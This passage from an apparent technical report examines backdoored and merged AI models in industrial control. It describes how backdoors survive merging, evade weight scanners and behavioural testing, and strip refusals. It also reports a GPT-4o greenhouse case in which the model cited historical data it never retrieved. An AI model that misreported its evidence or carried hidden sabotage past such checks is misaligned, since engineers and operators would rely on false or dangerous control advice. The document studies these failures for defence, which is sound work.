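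| Tasks | Succeeded | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control, easy | 73% | 2% |
| Motion control, medium | 76% | 7% |
| Motion control, hard | 16% | 65% |
| Material handling, easy | 98% | 0% |
| Material handling, medium | 93% | 2% |
| Material handling, hard | 28% | 32% |

Kim and colleagues also measured how often programs that passed a basic check of their format, inputs and outputs failed their task or broke a safety rule in the plant. This happened in 37% of accepted cases for GPT-5.5, and the rate ranged from 31% to 88% across all six models. Four more elaborate workflows, which generate a program and then verify it, did not consistently improve the results.

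The tasks cover moving machines and handling workpieces, not temperatures or chemical reactions, so the percentages do not apply directly to a process plant. They do show how often generated programs fail without any attack, so an engineer who finds a program that starts a lift too early has good reason to assume the error is accidental.

In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* (2026), An, Xiaoxia and colleagues used fine-tuning rather than model merging to make several language models write malicious PLC code when a trigger appeared in the request. The attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average. The malicious code was more than 95% similar in meaning to the benign version and passed quality validation, and the existing defences they tried did not work against the trigger.

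Research on chip design shows why ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor. In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) backdoored a language model that writes hardware description code, which engineers use to produce digital circuits. In one case, the model added a fault to an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared resource. The backdoored model still scored 97% as high as the clean model on a standard test because the test requests did not contain the trigger.

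The faulty arbiter misbehaved for only one of its 16 possible request patterns. A tester would have needed the trigger to obtain the bad code, then the right pattern to see it fail. Another backdoor made the model write a slower type of adding circuit that gave correct answers, so the circuit would have passed a test of correctness.

Control logic could similarly contain a fault that appears only under a condition that rarely arises in the plant. General degradation of the model would more often produce programs that fail early or in many different ways, and testing would catch many of them. In either case, the operator who encounters the fault may not be the engineer who used the model. The operator sees a machine behave oddly, perhaps months later, and has no reason to connect it with an AI model.

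### False confidence

A model can give an unfounded recommendation in the same confident tone as a sound one. In a greenhouse experiment, Rasheed and colleagues asked GPT-4o to raise the temperature from 28.4 °C to 31.0 °C, using records of an earlier run as a guide. The query for those records failed, but GPT-4o still set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan, and cited historical data it had never retrieved. The fan was the greenhouse's main means of cooling, so it probably worked against the heater. The failed query was visible in the query log but not in the recommendation or its justification.

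Some systems report a numerical confidence level with each recommendation. These levels are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the recommendations made with 90% confidence turn out to be right. General degradation of the model may worsen calibration across all inputs, which a team can detect by comparing the stated confidence with the outcomes. A backdoor could produce a wrong answer with 95% confidence on only a handful of inputs, far too few to noticeably change the averages in that comparison.

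Misplaced confidence can also come from tests that contain the same mistake as the program. One of the workflows in PLCWorld generated a program together with the properties for verifying it. The program was supposed to hand a workpiece to a receiver. It waited to release the workpiece until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The generated properties required the same impossible order, so the program passed verification and then got stuck in the simulated plant. If a corrupted model wrote both the logic and the tests, the sabotaged logic might likewise pass and the engineer would see a clean report.

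### Lost refusal

Sometimes a person asks for the unsafe advice. An engineer under pressure to keep a unit running might ask how to bypass a trip. A well-behaved assistant would decline, or point to the site's procedure for authorising a bypass. A merged model that no longer refuses such requests might explain how.

The TrojanMerge attack weakens refusals for every user, and Li and colleagues point out that, unlike a trigger, it leaves no recognisable sign in the input. SMOKE, the attack in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, weakens refusals mostly when a trigger is present, so the same question could get a refusal one day and full instructions the next. With either attack, an engineer who receives a fluent and helpful answer may not realise that the model should have refused.

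Both attacks used general collections of harmful requests, and neither tested questions about defeating an interlock. Safety training for public language models concentrates on subjects such as crime and weapons. Maintenance staff also have legitimate reasons to bypass a safeguard temporarily, so an uncorrupted model may already answer many of these questions. A plant would have to measure how often its model refused them before the merge to know whether the merge had made it worse.

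A model that no longer refuses unsafe requests can also make another failure more serious. Wen's scenarios include a changed alarm setting that causes a loss of alarm and protection. If the model had helped someone raise the vessel's alarm limit from 90 °C to 94 °C, the wrong setpoint of 93 °C would not have triggered an alarm.

### Backdoors in robots and learned controllers

The closest experiments on backdoors that reach physical equipment come from robotics. A survey, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), lists attacks on many kinds of robot control policy, including some on real machines. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) studied the setup most like an industrial advisory system. They put a backdoor in a LoRA adapter for a language model that turns a user's request into a movement command, and tested it in simulation and on a small robot car. Across four language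 models, the attack made the robot disobey the user an average of 83% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the robot acted correctly more than 93% of the time.

Another backdoor, when triggered, changed only the intermediate text the model wrote before producing the command. But when the system asked for the final command in its required format, the model usually produced the one the user had requested, and the robot moved correctly. A backdoor therefore has to affect the output that the next part of the system uses.

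In a plant, the design determines which of the model's outputs affects control. A backdoor that distorts only the explanation may have no effect if software extracts the setpoint from a structured field. But if an operator reads the explanation and decides what to enter, the explanation is the output that matters. An advisory model may therefore be vulnerable to an attack that failed on the robot.

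A second language model that compared each command with the user's request reduced the attack's success rate to 20%, but it increased the robot's response time from less than one second to 8 to 9 seconds. That delay is a serious problem for a moving robot but matters little for a vessel with a 20-minute time constant. However, the check relied on a clear request to compare with the command, and an operator who asks the model what the setpoint should be doesn't provide one.

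Younesi and colleagues attacked a neural network that sets the wheel speeds of a simulated warehouse-style robot. They added a small second network that multiplies those speeds by a number. In normal operation the number is 1, so the speeds stay the same, but it changes when the robot reaches a particular state near its charging station. The robot can then stop short of the charger or accelerate dangerously, and either would look like an accident, such as a sensor error.

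### What carries over to a merged model

An ordinary merge only changes existing weights, so it could not add the extra network used in that last attack. A merge attack would have to hide the behaviour in the controller's existing weights, and nobody seems to have tried this with an industrial controller.

The robot experiment carries over exactly in one case, when someone adds a single adapter to the base model's weights at full strength. The combined model then computes the same function as the base model with the adapter attached, apart from rounding. A backdoor like the one Xie and Wei-Kocsis built would work just as well, because the merge does not dilute it. Many people who download an adapter merge it into the base model and run the result, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that they often do no more than a quick check first.

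The outcome is much less certain when several contributed models are merged. The success rates of about 83%, for both the PLC code and the robot, come from unmerged models. Merging might dilute such a backdoor enough to remove it, although one designed for merging could survive, as in general language models. But the experiments on general language models mostly measured whether a model produced a fixed word, label or web address. A malicious control program also has to be valid and suit the engineer's request, so it may be harder to preserve through a merge than a single wrong setpoint.

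Delivering the trigger is a separate difficulty. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most backdoor research on learned controllers uses games or simplified settings in which the attacker controls everything the model observes. A real robot combines camera images with internal measurements that an outsider can't alter, and attacking one reliably required the new method developed in the paper. A plant model might read hundreds of sensor values and a few documents, and an outside contractor may control only one of those documents. The attack by Younesi and colleagues avoids this problem because its trigger is a state the robot reaches in its normal work, so the attacker sends nothing while the robot is running. If a merged model could carry such a backdoor, restricting who can write to the model's inputs would not prevent the backdoor from activating.

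In a federated industrial model, a backdoor would also have to survive further training by the honest sites. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes a backdoor for robot policies that is meant to survive when a user fine-tunes the model for a new task, which suggests that further training does not reliably remove backdoors. But a backdoor that survives fine-tuning might not survive a merge, because fine-tuning may barely change the weights that carry the backdoor, while averaging shrinks one site's change wherever it is in the network.

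## Can a malicious contribution be detected?

Defenders can detect some malicious contributions, but no method seems to work reliably against an attacker who has prepared for it. Available methods examine a model's file and origin, its weights, its internal activity while it runs, or its outputs. A plant that merges models itself can use all of them. If a vendor hosts the merged model, the plant can test only the outputs, and the vendor has to run the other checks.

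### The file and its origin

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can put malicious code in a model file or its metadata so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners look for such code and need only the file. A team should run them before anyone loads the model. They cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because it consists only of numbers, like the rest of the weights.

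A team can also check a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* points out that anyone can verify a public base model this way. The check would catch a base model that someone altered after its release and prevent an accidental mismatch like the one in the WizardCoder example. But it can raise a false alarm, since converting a model to another number format also changes the hash.

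A matching hash shows only that a file is the one its publisher released, and in a merge attack the publisher may be the attacker. Signed origin records have the same limit. A plant also cannot easily investigate every supplier. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses. This is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that a US intelligence research agency announced in 2019.

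### The size and direction of weight changes

A defender who has the base model can calculate every contributor's task vector before merging and look for outliers. The simplest measure is the vector's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for the vector (3, 4). A backdoor strengthened to survive dilution might need an unusually large change. But ordinary training choices also affect size. In the LoBAM experiments, full fine-tuning moved a model much further from its base than LoRA adapters did, so a size limit set for one method would be useless for the other.

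Direction can be measured with the cosine distance between two task vectors u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the size of u. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues tried this check on RogueMerge by calculating each task vector's average distance from the others in the merge. In the jailbreaking attack, the malicious vector's average was 0.9634, within the benign range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. Any cut-off that rejected it for being too close to the others would also have rejected at least one benign vector. All the distances are near 1 because benign vectors for different tasks are almost unrelated, so they share no common direction against which to compare a malicious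 vector.

They also tested whether the malicious and benign vectors formed separate groups, using a silhouette score. For each vector, the score compares the average distance a to its own group with the average distance b to the other group:

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The score was 0.0215, so the vectors were hardly closer to others in their own group than to those in the other group. Average distances of 0.96 within a group and 0.98 between groups would give about the same score.

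Direction might be more informative when every contributor trains for the same task, as in a federated system. Pawlak and colleagues found that task vectors for the same image task point in fairly similar directions, which gives a defender something to compare against. But a backdoored model also learns the task, so its task vector may point in nearly the same direction. Pawlak and colleagues also found that the backdoor vectors of simple BadNets attacks had cosine similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 with one another, which suggests comparing a new contribution with a library of known backdoors. However, isolating a backdoor vector requires a clean version of the same contributed model, which the defender does not have.

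### Scanning adapters

An adapter scanner can examine how a weight change is spread across directions, as well as its size. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so its weight changes should concentrate in a few directions. An adapter of rank r changes a weight matrix along at most r independent directions, each with a strength. If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest direction holds 80% of the total, compared with 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

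The scanner examines four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism. For each matrix it calculates five numbers:

- the strength of the strongest direction
- the overall size of the change
- the strongest direction's share of the total strength
- how evenly the directions share that total
- how extreme the individual entries are

A simple statistical classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated it on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). It then correctly classified another 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters per family.

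Size contributed little to this result. A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen malicious model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Overall size alone had an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 on the calibration adapters, while the best measure of shape reached 0.98 on Llama.

A perfect score on 100 adapters does not rule out false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.8%, a test of 50 clean adapters would show no false alarms about 5% of the time. At that rate, checking 10,000 honest adapters on a public hub would produce about 580 false alarms. A plant checking four contributions would usually get none, and would have time to investigate one if it occurred. A bigger concern is that the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also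 assume that the attacker does not know about the detector.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* suggests that such a scanner may not work on a different model. Its weight detector measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies from one matrix to another. The AUC was 1.000 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but 0.65 on a Qwen model with 7 billion and 0.56 on a Llama model with 1 billion. Other measures worked on the Llama model, but no similar measure exceeded 0.70 on the larger Qwen model, where the random starting point of training affected the measurement more than the amount of poisoned data did. The test on the larger Qwen model had only four clean adapters, so the 0.65 is a rough estimate.

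Detection also depends on the adapter's rank. With a threshold set for rank 16, the detector missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and raised a false alarm on every clean adapter of rank 32. An adapter's settings file lists its rank, so a team could set a separate threshold for each rank, but it would need clean and poisoned adapters of each rank to do so.

TrojAI gives more independent evidence because separate teams tested each detector on models withheld from its developers. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models for which the defender has a reference set. It became much less effective on large, complex models.

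Adapters should be scanned before they are merged. *LoRAScan* (2026) warns that merging an adapter into its base model can dilute the signs of a backdoor. Adding four rank-16 adapters can also produce a rank-64 change, for which a scanner calibrated on single adapters has no valid threshold. But scanning each adapter separately can still miss an attack, since Ding's colluding adapters both passed PEFTGuard.

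### Reading a trigger from the weights

Most weight scanners report only that a model looks suspicious. Khilar (2026) tries to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If a certain word triggers the backdoor, the changes should act unusually strongly on that word.

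The raw measurements mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar ranked all the tokens for two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore repeats the measurement on several clean models and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score lies above their average. For example, a token that scores 9, where clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, is only 0.5 standard deviations above the average. A token that scores 3, where clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, is 10 standard deviations above it and much more suspicious.

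Khilar tested a method that ranks tokens to find a backdoor's trigger. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. A defender needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no examples of backdoors. Obtaining five versions would be a modest burden for a plant. In a separate check for false alarms, the method initially flagged two of six clean models. It flagged none after Khilar corrected for differences in the size of their weight changes.

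Attackers who prepared for the scan reduced its success to zero, in one case without weakening the backdoor. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights, and the language models in most merging experiments have at least 7 billion.

It may not be possible to detect every malicious contribution. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. He also cites an argument suggesting that a backdoor installed by ordinary fine-tuning is easier to find, because an investigator can learn to reconstruct a behaviour that training can teach. A contributor can use either method. But the proofs do not cover merging, which might well destroy a carefully constructed backdoor.

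### Internal activations

As a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A trigger must change some of these activations to change the output. Monitoring activations requires access to the running model, and a monitor normally raises an alarm when a trigger arrives, not before deployment.

An adapter's matrix A compresses a layer's input into r numbers, and its matrix B then expands them. LoRAScan monitors the compressed numbers at 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model, and rejects an input if the activity concentrates in a sharp spike. It rejected 98.49% of attacks without significantly harming performance on clean inputs. After a team merges the adapter into the model, the model no longer computes these compressed numbers. The team would have to keep the adapter and calculate them separately, and the published result does not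 show that this would work when several adapters are merged.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into simpler features, to look for features that respond to a trigger. It tested models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German when given a fixed trigger. Some features almost perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from similar prompts without it. But the researchers could make this comparison only because they knew the trigger, which plant operators would not know.

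A monitor might be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier tests in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of the probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. However, researchers had backdoored these models under controlled conditions, and it is unclear whether merging would preserve the signal that the probes detect.

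The false-alarm rate matters more for a monitor than for a one-time scan because a monitor checks every input. Suppose a plant's model makes 1,000 recommendations a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. The staff would have to investigate 120 false alarms a year. An attacker might use the trigger only once, and the staff might well have stopped paying attention to alarms by then.

### Searching for a hidden output

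A trigger scanner runs the model and works backwards to find the phrase that activates a backdoor. It can't try every phrase. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 185 years.

BAIT, a scanner published in 2025, searches for the output an attacker has trained a model to produce. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that if a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, giving it the first word may be enough to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

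Suppose the hidden output is "All readings are normal". The scanner takes a set of ordinary prompts and makes every answer begin with "All". A clean model continues differently for different prompts, while a backdoored one tends to add "readings are normal" each time. The scanner repeats this with every token in the vocabulary as the first token, scores how consistent the continuations are, and flags the model if any score exceeds a threshold. It needs the model's output probabilities but no training data. A team could run it on a contributed model or the merged one.

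BAIT's developers tested it on 153 language models. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for other methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that BAIT also took first place in TrojAI's language-model competition. Reese and colleagues think working backwards to the trigger was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it takes a lot of computing.

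The scanner BAIT failed against RogueMerge. Zhang and colleagues report that the attacker's real output scored 0.38, far below the detection threshold of 0.85. Another scanner, GenLLMGuard, did not include the trigger among its 20 best guesses. BAIT's good results elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that it can detect a backdoor designed for merging.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also notes that BAIT does not apply to attacks that remove a model's refusals, because the harmful answer differs with each question. Malicious control code that varies with each request would probably cause the same difficulty. A corrupted setpoint such as "88" might be too short for BAIT, since there may be nothing left to predict after the first token. A benign plant assistant could also cause a false alarm if it always gives the same safety warning, because the words after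 the first would never vary. BAIT's published tests do not cover these industrial cases.

### Recovering triggers from memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the scanner behind Microsoft's announcement. Language models tend to memorise training data, including the examples used to plant a backdoor. The scanner therefore prompts the model to repeat memorised text, picks out phrases that could be triggers, and ranks them by their effect on the model.

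When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model's attention focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. The scanner can detect these signs without finding the exact phrase, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. It needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy for comparison or any knowledge of what the backdoor does.

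The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

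In a harder case, the backdoor made models write insecure code that varied from request to request. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models. Microsoft describes such variable outputs as a limitation of the scanner, which matters for models that write control logic.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides an outside check of the scanner's first step, sampling text from the model. Of 512 texts that a backdoored model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own activation-based method ranked that text second, but ranked meaningless strings of numbers first and third. The check covered only the sampling step, and the trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, not a fixed phrase. Still, the result suggests that a model's memory is a poor source of clues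 when the trigger is a topic or a tone.

Recovering the exact trigger is harder than recognising a backdoored model. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which one family of methods recovered only about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as a method that sampled sentences at random. A defender does not always need the exact phrase, but it is difficult to demonstrate what the backdoor does without a working trigger.

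### How much ordinary testing can find

The most direct test is to give the model many realistic plant scenarios and check its recommendations. This works on contributed and merged models alike, and even on a hosted model. Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of scenarios, chosen independently, and the backdoor always works when it does. The probability that n tests all miss it is:

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

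If the trigger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, 1,000 tests miss it 37% of the time, and 3,000 tests miss it 5% of the time. A 95% chance of encountering the trigger requires about 3/p tests, where p is the fraction of scenarios that contain it. The table shows how quickly testing becomes impractical as the trigger gets rarer.

| Trigger appears in | Missed by 1,000 tests | Missed by 3,000 tests | Missed by 100,000 tests |
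|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenarios | 37% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 100,000 scenarios | 99.0% | 97.0% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 scenarios | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

If a trigger appears in one in a million scenarios, a tester needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering it, which takes 35 days at one test per second. An attacker can also choose a phrase that never occurs in normal plant data, and tests that use only ordinary scenarios will never find it.

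Even the favourable figures are optimistic. If the backdoor works on only 80% of the inputs that contain the trigger, 3,000 tests have a 9% chance of missing the 1-in-1,000 trigger, rather than 5%. The figures also assume that the tests are independent, which near-copies of the same operating day are not. Someone must also recognise the failure, and a recommendation of 88 °C for the vessel that normally runs at 80 °C might pass as reasonable.

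A clean test result is still useful evidence about accidental faults. If 3,000 representative scenarios produce no failures, the failure rate in similar use is probably below 0.1%. That estimate assumes the plant's inputs will have the same mix as the test's, so it doesn't apply when an attacker can deliver the trigger at a time of their choosing.

Testers can improve their chances of detecting a poisoned adapter by trying unusual phrases. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested this on adapters that classify prompts as malicious or benign. It placed many different phrases before ordinary prompts, then measured their average effect and whether one phrase had a much larger effect than the others. This behavioural detector separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly when the phrases included words similar to the trigger. When they did not, it caught 83% to 87% of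 the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and on the smaller Qwen model the weight detector caught the rest. The behavioural detector's thresholds also worked on a larger model without adjustment.

Words similar to the trigger helped detection because the backdoor had learned a broader pattern than the exact trigger. The trigger was a citation of a technical standard, and other citations from the same series activated the backdoor 96% of the time. Citations with the same structure from other series activated it only 17% of the time, so testers could not use a few examples to cover citations in general. The search for a single phrase that stood out failed completely on a different trigger made of common words.

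A search for conditional behaviour also finds harmless examples. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an instruction to answer in Spanish works much like a trigger. A plant assistant might likewise have a legitimate reason to change its format whenever it sees an alarm code. Reese and colleagues add that models often learn false shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers may be able to exploit these "natural trojans". Flagging such a shortcut as sabotage would be a mistake, but the shortcut may still be a fault worth fixing.

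*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a 2025 method that treats a conflict between a model's reasoning and its final answer as a sign of a backdoor. The method needs no access to the weights, so a customer could use it on a hosted model. But models without backdoors also give poor explanations, as when GPT-4o cited greenhouse records it had never retrieved.

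Attacks that need no trigger are easier to find by testing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who tries suitable harmful requests will see the same success rate as the attacker. In a merge by task arithmetic, RogueMerge raised the jailbreak success rate on familiar prompts from 3% to 76%, which a few dozen requests should reveal. But adaptive attacks have passed behavioural screening before and after merging.

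### Comparing merges that leave one contributor out

Scanning contributions before merging can show which one to reject, but only a test of the merged model examines the weights that the plant will run. That test matters for attacks like MergeBackdoor, which appear only after the merge. Removing contributors one at a time can help trace a known fault, and comparing the resulting models might also reveal an unknown one. This method is inferred from how merging works and has no published results as a defence.

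Suppose a team merges models from four contributors, A, B, C and D. It also builds four merges that each leave out a different contributor, and runs all five on the same scenarios. If the merge without B recommends 80 °C and the other four recommend 88 °C, B's contribution is necessary for the higher setpoint.

The comparison flags the recommendation even if nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. It does not show that B is malicious, because an honest contribution should also change some recommendations. A change outside the task B's model was supplied for would be more suspicious, since an off-task backdoor causes changes of that kind.

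When the team removes a model from the merge to test its effect, it should keep the remaining coefficients fixed. In a simple average of four models, each has a coefficient of 1/4. Recalculating the average for three models would raise each coefficient to 1/3, so a change in the result could come from the larger coefficients rather than the missing model. TIES complicates the comparison further because removing one contributor can change the sign selected for a weight and restore another contributor's discarded entry.

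The test requires five times as many model runs and still finds nothing unless one of the scenarios contains the trigger. It could also underestimate an attack like BadMerging, whose trigger can have some effect even without the attacker's contribution.

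## Can a merge be repaired, or made so that a backdoor does not survive?

Several repairs weaken backdoors in merged models, and two removed a backdoor almost completely in tests, one from image classifiers and one from a language model. Both also lowered the models' ordinary performance. A team can repair every merge without first finding out which contributor is malicious, which is useful because detection is unreliable. None of the tests below used an industrial control model.

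### Dilution by other models

The easiest defence is to merge more models, because every clean model added to a simple average shrinks the backdoored model's share. The ten-model merge that Pawlak and colleagues built is a best case for this defence, because its nine clean models were image classifiers for the same task. They cut the success rate of the BadNets attack to below 0.3%, and the merged model was as accurate on clean images as a merge of ten clean models. The defender needed nine such models but no data or knowledge of the attack. If the nine had been trained for different tasks, averaging would have diluted each useful ability as much as the backdoor.

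Dilution is much less effective against attacks designed for merging. BadMerging often survived the same ten-model merge, partly because its trigger exploits a weakness in the base model. Clean models share that weakness, so adding them to the merge does not dilute it.

Pawlak and colleagues also discuss a 2024 proposal by Arora and colleagues, who observed that merging several backdoored models can cancel their backdoors and called this a "free lunch". In the earlier toy model, a trigger works if it raises the score of the attacker's answer by at least 4. Suppose two models have unrelated backdoors, and each model raises the score by 6 for its own trigger and by 0 for the other's. Averaging the models leaves a rise of 3 for each trigger, so both backdoors fail even though neither model was clean.

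A team cannot count on malicious contributions to cancel each other, because the cancellation depends on the backdoors being unrelated, and different BadMerging backdoors change the weights in similar directions. If each model also raised the score by 4 for the other's trigger, the average rise would be (6 + 4)/2 = 5, and both backdoors would work. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones. Even with the best existing merging method they tried, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two backdoored tasks. It also became more successful on the tasks that came from the clean models.

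### Subtracting a backdoor

Subtracting the attacker's backdoor vector would weaken the attack. The defender does not have that vector, but can make a substitute. Pawlak and colleagues fine-tune one model with a simple backdoor of their own, such as a white square in the image, and another without it. They then subtract the difference from the merged model:

θ(repaired) = θ(merged) − k × (θ(own backdoor) − θ(clean))

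Here k sets the strength of the subtraction. The defender can use any dataset and doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's trigger, target or task. The defence works only to the extent that the two backdoors point in similar directions.

A two-weight example shows the cost. Let the attacker's backdoor be (5, 0) and the defender's be (3, 4), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. This is a realistic value, since Pawlak and colleagues report similarities of 0.50 to 0.67 between the BadMerging and BadNets types. With k = 1, the subtraction leaves:

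(5, 0) − (3, 4) = (2, −4)

The backdoor shrinks from 5 to 2, but the second weight, which was unrelated to the attack, moves by 4. Removing the backdoor completely would take a k of 5/3 and move the second weight by 6.7. Such changes can damage useful skills.

In the ten-model merge, subtraction reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 17–21% on one dataset, and from 84% to 65–67% on the other. It lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It hardly affected the stronger attack that combines several backdoor vectors, which still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

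In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that subtraction reduced accuracy much more when they merged classifiers for six different tasks. Subtraction cut BadMerging's success from 98% to 64%, but average accuracy fell from 64% to 43%. Against LoBAM, the attack that uses LoRA adapters, success fell from 86% to 9% and accuracy from 58% to 39%. They may have subtracted more strongly, which in the toy example removes more of the backdoor and does more damage. Ten models for one task can probably also tolerate more damage than six models with separate skills. Zhu and colleagues were comparing subtraction with their own method, so they may not have tuned subtraction as carefully as its inventors did.

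### Resetting suspicious weights

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose, Defense-Aware Merging, tries to find the weight changes that carry the backdoor and undo only those. It has four steps:

1. For each task, the defender computes a small change to the inputs that disturbs the model's predictions. This change stands in for the unknown trigger.
2. One mask, a list that marks certain weights, picks out those where the tasks interfere with each other. A second mask picks out those that react strongly to the stand-in trigger.
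3. The defender adjusts the two masks in turn, looking for a merged model that performs well on both ordinary and disturbed inputs.
4. Every marked weight goes back to its value in the base model.

If a task vector is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3) and the masks mark the third weight, the vector becomes (0.4, −0.1, 0). This removes the backdoor, but also any useful skill that depended on the third weight.

The method needs examples of every task but no labels for them. Without labels, it cannot check whether a prediction is right, so it selects settings that make the model's predictions more confident. Confidence is a weak substitute for accuracy in a plant, where a confident wrong answer may be the main danger.

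Compared with existing merging methods, Defense-Aware Merging lowered attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 1%. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time would still succeed 60% of the time after a 10-point reduction. Yang and colleagues tested image classifiers and several kinds of backdoor.

### Training a model to counteract the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues get a much larger reduction by training one more model and merging it with the backdoored result. They work with features, the internal numbers an image classifier uses to choose a label. They separate the features that determine an image's correct class from the rest, which a trigger could change without disturbing the image's real content. They then learn a visual pattern to stand in for the attacker's trigger, one that strongly changes the second group of features and barely changes the first.

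Next, they fine-tune a copy of the base model to classify images correctly with or without the pattern, including the most harmful small variations of it. During this training they mix the copy's features with those of the backdoored model, to imitate the merge that will follow. Finally, they combine the two task vectors:

θ(repaired) = θ(base) + (1 − α) × τ(merged) + α × τ(new)

The value of α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the repair goes. Mixing features is a good imitation of mixing weights only if the features of an averaged model are close to the average of the two models' features. For models fine-tuned from one base, Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the error:

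error ≤ ½ × α(1 − α) × λ × ‖θ(new) − θ(merged)‖²

In this formula, λ bounds how sharply the features curve as the weights change, and is not a merging coefficient. The limit is largest at α = 0.5 and grows with the square of the distance between the models, so the imitation may be poor if fine-tuning has moved them far apart.

The defender needs a set of general images, here 10,000 from ImageNet, but does not need to know which contribution is malicious. In the six-task merge, BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.4% to 0.5%, and LoBAM's from 86.1% to 3.8%. Zhu and colleagues then redesigned the attack to resist their defence, but its success rate still fell from almost 100% to 2.4%. This is the strongest result among the image defences, although an outside attacker might find a better countermeasure than they did. The formula also shrinks every original contribution by a factor of 1 − α,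 so part of the effect may be ordinary dilution.

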